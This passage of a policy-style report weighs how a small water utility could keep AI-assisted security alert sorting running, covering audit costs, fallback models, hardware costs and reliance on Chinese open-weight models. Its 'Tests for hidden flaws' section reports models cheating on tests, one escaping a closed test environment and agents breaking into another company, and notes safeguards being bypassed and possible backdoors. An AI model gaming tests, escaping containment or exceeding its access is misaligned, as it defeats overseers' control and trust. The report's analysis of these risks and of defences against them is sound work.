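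Cost would usually prevent the utility from going further. At the two cents per request assumed earlier, 9,000 requests a month cost about $2,160 a year. If a specialist charged $2,000 a day, a ten-day inspection would cost $20,000, or more than nine years of the utility's payments for the model. Audits would also be hard for the provider to accommodate, because if 1,000 customers each sent auditors for two days a year, about eight audits would be under way every working day.

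DORA offers the smallest financial firms a cheaper alternative. A microenterprise may agree to delegate its audit rights to an independent third party appointed by the provider, and can ask that third party for information at any time. Letting the provider choose the auditor is a weakness, but an affordable report is still better than no inspection. DORA also provides for a pool of auditors. If 40 utilities shared the $20,000 inspection, each would pay $500, and they could choose the auditor.

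The utility also has no contract with the model's provider, because it bought the application from another company. It can get rights against the provider only through the seller, which may not have obtained those rights itself. The utility has a better chance of negotiating terms with the seller, since one customer matters more to a small software firm than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Subject | What the utility may find in standard terms | What it could ask the seller to add |
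|---|---|---|
| Model changes | Notice that a model will retire | The name of the model in use, and notice before the seller changes it or the standing instructions |
| Filter changes | No specific promise | A daily test of sample alerts, with the results sent to the utility |
| Logs | The utility's own inputs and outputs | The stop reason for every request, and the names of all companies that handled it |
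| Audit | A report from the provider's chosen auditor | A share in a joint audit that covers change records and access to prompts |
| Termination | An end to the service after notice, or immediate suspension | A second model, already tested on the utility's alerts |
| Urgent help | Ordinary customer support | A contact who answers at night and can switch models |

Someone still has to enforce these terms. The utility's right to receive test results every morning is of little use if nobody reads them, and the seller may no longer answer the telephone number it gave as a night-time contact. The duty officer could check this by calling the number at 2:10 one morning and asking the seller to switch to the second model.

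## Running models in-house: capability, cost and remaining risks

If the seller has no second model, the utility could run one itself, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July. But the model has to be good enough for the work, and someone has to maintain it.

### The gap in general ability

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models from different years, and finds the first day a publicly available hosted model scored at least as high.

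On 3 December, the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

A model falls another day behind every day. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. If the utility downloaded Kimi now and kept it for a year, it would then be about 15 months behind, so in-house models need regular replacement too.

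Other measurements mostly give a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag for another Chinese model.

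The choice of test questions may explain some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle alerts it has never seen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also report a gap in practical work. In a trial of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

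A gap of several months may make no difference to alert sorting. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and the utility's analysts spend about a minute on each alert. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so its estimate may favour open models, but the utility can check the claim by running its 250 old alerts through both models.

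### The gap in security work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared hosted and open-weight models on hacking tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. One network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds results from three new networks with stronger defences.

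| Open-weight model | Test | Similar hosted model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's earlier networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

These tests mainly measure skill at attack. Some of that skill also applies to defence, because an analyst has to take a script apart to learn what it does, much as an attacker would study a target. The tests do not measure how often a model puts an alert in the wrong queue.

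The comparisons also measure what models can do when they don't refuse. A hosted model that refuses to read the script is less useful to the duty officer than an open-weight model that is seven months behind but answers. But open-weight models can refuse too. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, which the utility would need to analyse malware. AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

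Developers can also limit a model before they release it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the effect on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The released version still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

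The utility could not undo this by changing a setting or applying for trusted access. It would have to choose another model or train the missing knowledge back in, which a three-person team cannot do. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% in Moonshot's test, so a customer that needs a model for security work should not choose one on general scores alone.

### What a permanent service would cost

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculate how long it takes for in-house hardware to pay for itself. Their formula covers hardware and electricity and leaves staff costs for future work. With staff included, the break-even time in months is:

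t = H ÷ (A − E − S)

H is the price of the hardware, A is the monthly bill for the hosted service it replaces, E is the monthly cost of electricity, and S is the monthly cost of staff. If E + S is greater than A, the hardware never pays for itself.

Pan and colleagues calculated that small models break even within about three months, while the largest take up to 69 months. But they assume that a company keeps its hardware fully occupied throughout the working day. Under that assumption, a $2,000 graphics card replaces about $900 of GPT-5 output a month, whereas the water utility spends only $180 a month, for 9,000 requests.

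Its card would also have to run day and night, which costs up to $63 a month at Pan and colleagues' figures of 575 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Without staff costs, the card would pay for itself in 2,000 ÷ (180 − 63), or about 17 months. If someone spends eight hours a month on updates and tests, at an assumed $50 an hour, the monthly running cost rises to $463. The utility would then lose money even if the card were free, and it would need about 23,000 requests a month to cover the running costs.

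A card of this size holds only a small model. GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it needs about 700 gigabytes of memory, plus room for the text it is working on. Twelve of the 80-gigabyte processors that Pan and colleagues priced at $15,000 each would be enough, for a total of $180,000. Their electricity would cost $526 a month, nearly three times the whole hosted bill.

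Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts that model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The utility would need at least 38 of the same processors, costing at least $570,000, just to load it. Storing the parameters less precisely would reduce the hardware needed but could make the answers worse.

These hardware prices date from 2025, but cheaper processors would not change the result for the utility, because staff and electricity each cost more than the hosted service. Hosted models have also become better value. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) finds that an open-weight model was the strongest available at 41% of the budgets it examined in June and at 3% by the end of October. A small organisation therefore needs a reason other than price to run its own model.

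### What a standby would cost

The utility could keep its hosted service and rent processors for GLM-5.2 only in emergencies. Twelve processors would cost $24 an hour, assuming a price of $2 an hour each. Four four-hour drills and one three-day emergency a year would take 88 hours and cost $2,112, almost exactly as much as a year of the hosted service. Renting the processors all year would cost about $210,000.

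The utility can compare renting with buying by dividing the purchase price by what it saves on each hour of use:

180,000 ÷ (24 − 0.72) ≈ 7,700 hours

The 0.72 is the hourly cost of electricity if the organisation owns its processors. At 88 hours of use a year, buying them would take about 88 years to pay off.

| | Hosted service alone | Small model in-house | GLM-5.2 in-house | Hosted service plus rented GLM-5.2 |
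|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | $2,000 | $180,000 | None |
| Requests, electricity or rent, per year | $2,160 | $756 | $6,300 | $4,272 |
| Extra staff time per year (assumed) | None | 96 hours | 384 hours | 40 hours |
| Total over four years | $8,600 | $24,000 | $282,000 | $25,000 |
| Works without an internet connection | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The utility would need to prepare the standby in advance by storing a copy of the model beside the rented processors. Downloading 700 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes at least 93 minutes, longer than the hour the duty officer may have. The utility would also depend on the cloud company having twelve processors free that night. If an attack hit every water company in the region, they might all request processors at once. Reserving the processors would solve this, but the price would be closer to that of a permanent service.

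A small model on the utility's own premises protects against different failures. It can run on the site's diesel generator when a storm has cut the internet connection, but it may not be able to explain an unfamiliar script. Using both arrangements would cost about $16,000 more over four years than using the small model alone.

ComplexDiscovery reports that the code reviewer at DoorDash, the US food delivery company, sends simpler tasks to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and harder ones to Claude Fable 5. In DoorDash's own tests, the pair did better and cost less than its previous combination of Claude models. The utility would have more reason to divide its alerts by sensitivity than by difficulty, and to keep in-house any that contain network diagrams, even when they are easy to sort.

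### Why American companies run Chinese models

Most open-weight models that come close to the best hosted ones are Chinese. In a joint report on 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) warned that American companies were becoming dependent on these Chinese models. They compared this to the spread of Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their view that removing the models would likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions.

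The committee chairs accept that companies have good reasons to choose these models. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), a letter sent during the investigation, cites competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater freedom to customise. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* reports that Airbnb and DoorDash have not paid any Chinese developer. It also reports that the committees agree that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

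The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because an engineer has to climb a mast to replace a radio, while a company can delete a model in seconds. Rebuilding what the company has built around the model is harder. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. A company that had built the same system around a hosted American model would probably face a similar delay.

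Models are harder to find than radios. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. The seller of the water utility's application could do the same, and the utility could not tell from the product's name. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and the utility can ask its seller for one without waiting for a law.

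The chairs also point out that developers can change their terms. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company could usually keep the copy it has, but might not get later versions.

The US government could also stop an American utility from using a Chinese model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) lists a proposal to bar these models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Unlike with Fable 5, nobody could switch the model off remotely, but the utility would have to stop using it by the legal deadline. It could avoid that risk by using Amazon Ergo, released eleven days after the report, though this would mean giving up 84 days of progress on Raschka's measure.

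### Tests for hidden flaws

The chairs warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Their most specific evidence is a finding by independent researchers that some of the models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This is a serious concern for a company that uses such a model to write software, but less so for one that uses it to sort alerts. The finding does not establish that a developer planted the flaw, since training on censored or uneven material might produce the same effect.

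Testers have also found models that ignore instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught the model breaking the rules of some tests. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment to look up answers online. This behaviour is dangerous in a model with access to a company's systems. It is not limited to Chinese models, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

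Safeguards against misuse are weaker. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security mixed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but the House report also describes testers who reduced the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. This can help defenders, because an organisation could pay to remove refusals from its own copy. The change might also affect the model's other answers, so the organisation would have to repeat all its tests.

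These results do not show a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model, nor could they rule one out, even with access to the parameters. Knowing the training data would help, but Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none fully disclosed how its data was put together. A utility that buys an American open-weight model instead would still have to trust that model's developer.

The utility can limit the damage instead. It could run two models from unrelated developers on every alert and send the alert to a person unless both classify it as safe to archive. A hidden trigger in one model would fail unless the other made the same mistake. If the models disagreed on 3% of 300 daily alerts, the team would have nine more to read. The utility should also block the in-house model's machine from the internet and the pump network, which costs little and works however the model was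 trained.

### Cheaper ways to keep working

A second hosted provider, such as a company hosting an open-weight model, costs almost nothing until the utility uses it. In AISI's tests, a long run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices. If the company hosting the open-weight model also failed, the utility could rent processors and run the same model itself, with prompts and tests it had already checked. The utility would still need to confirm that the host had not altered the model, and one more company would see its data.

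Utilities could also share a service. Suppose 40 of them bought the $180,000 machine, replaced it every four years and employed five specialists at $150,000 each, just enough to have one on duty at all hours. Each utility would pay about $20,000 a year. That is more than nine times its hosted bill, but most of the money would pay for people who can read a malicious script, and the utility has few of them. The members would own the service together, as banks own SWIFT, so no outside company could change it against their wishes. But each utility would have only one vote in 40, and a single fault or break-in could affect them all.

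An organisation can pay an incident-response firm in advance to provide human experts during an attack. They are useful for the investigation, but not for the several hundred alerts that arrive on an ordinary day. The firm may also use the same hosted model as its client.

The team could go back to reading alerts by hand. Reading 300 alerts a day at a minute each takes five hours, which three people can manage for a short time if they accept rough sorting. They would cope better with regular practice and a written order of priority that starts with alerts from the workstations that program pump controllers.

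| | Know what the system does | Decide what it may do | Stop it | Replace it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house model | Partly: full records and exact reruns, but no reasons | Mostly, within limits set in training | Yes | Yes, if already tested |
| Second provider | Slightly, by comparing answers | Slightly, by choosing between two sets of guardrails | No change | Yes, unless both fail or refuse together |
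| Shared service | Partly, and members can question its staff | Jointly with other members | Yes, for its own alerts | Yes, unless every member needs help at once |
| Retained firm | Yes, for the incident it investigates | No | It can advise | Only for investigations |
| Manual work | Yes, because the officer can explain each choice | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a few days |

Manual work restores the most control but handles the fewest alerts, so it complements a second provider well, which handles the most alerts but restores the least control. For most small utilities, combining the two is a better first investment than buying hardware to run models in-house.

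### Practising the switch

DoorDash's six months is an estimate, and companies tend to discover forgotten connections only when they turn something off. Hugging Face replaced a hosted model during a real incident but did not say how long recovery took. The water utility therefore cannot tell from either case how quickly it could recover.

It could find out by revoking the application's credentials one night without telling the duty officer. The team would time each stage until the standby was sorting alerts correctly:

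| Stage | Minutes (assumed) |
|---|---|
| Notice that the model has stopped | 5 |
| Decide to switch | 10 |
| Start the rented processors and load the model | 25 |
| Check the standby on 25 old alerts | 15 |
| Total | 55 |

This would barely fit within the hour the utility has to stop an intruder. Managers can shorten the second stage at no cost by deciding beforehand that the duty officer may switch without calling anyone.

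At 300 alerts a day, about eleven would arrive during those 55 minutes, and the officer could read them in roughly eleven minutes while the processors started. In a short outage, the officer should therefore begin by reading alerts manually, which protects the pumps sooner than any standby model.

A one-night exercise would miss problems that build up slowly. The team could instead run on the standby for a full week and record the mistakes and extra hours of work. If the error rate doubled, the utility would have the service running again but without the protection it used to provide. Switching back also needs a test, as it did when Fable 5 returned in July.
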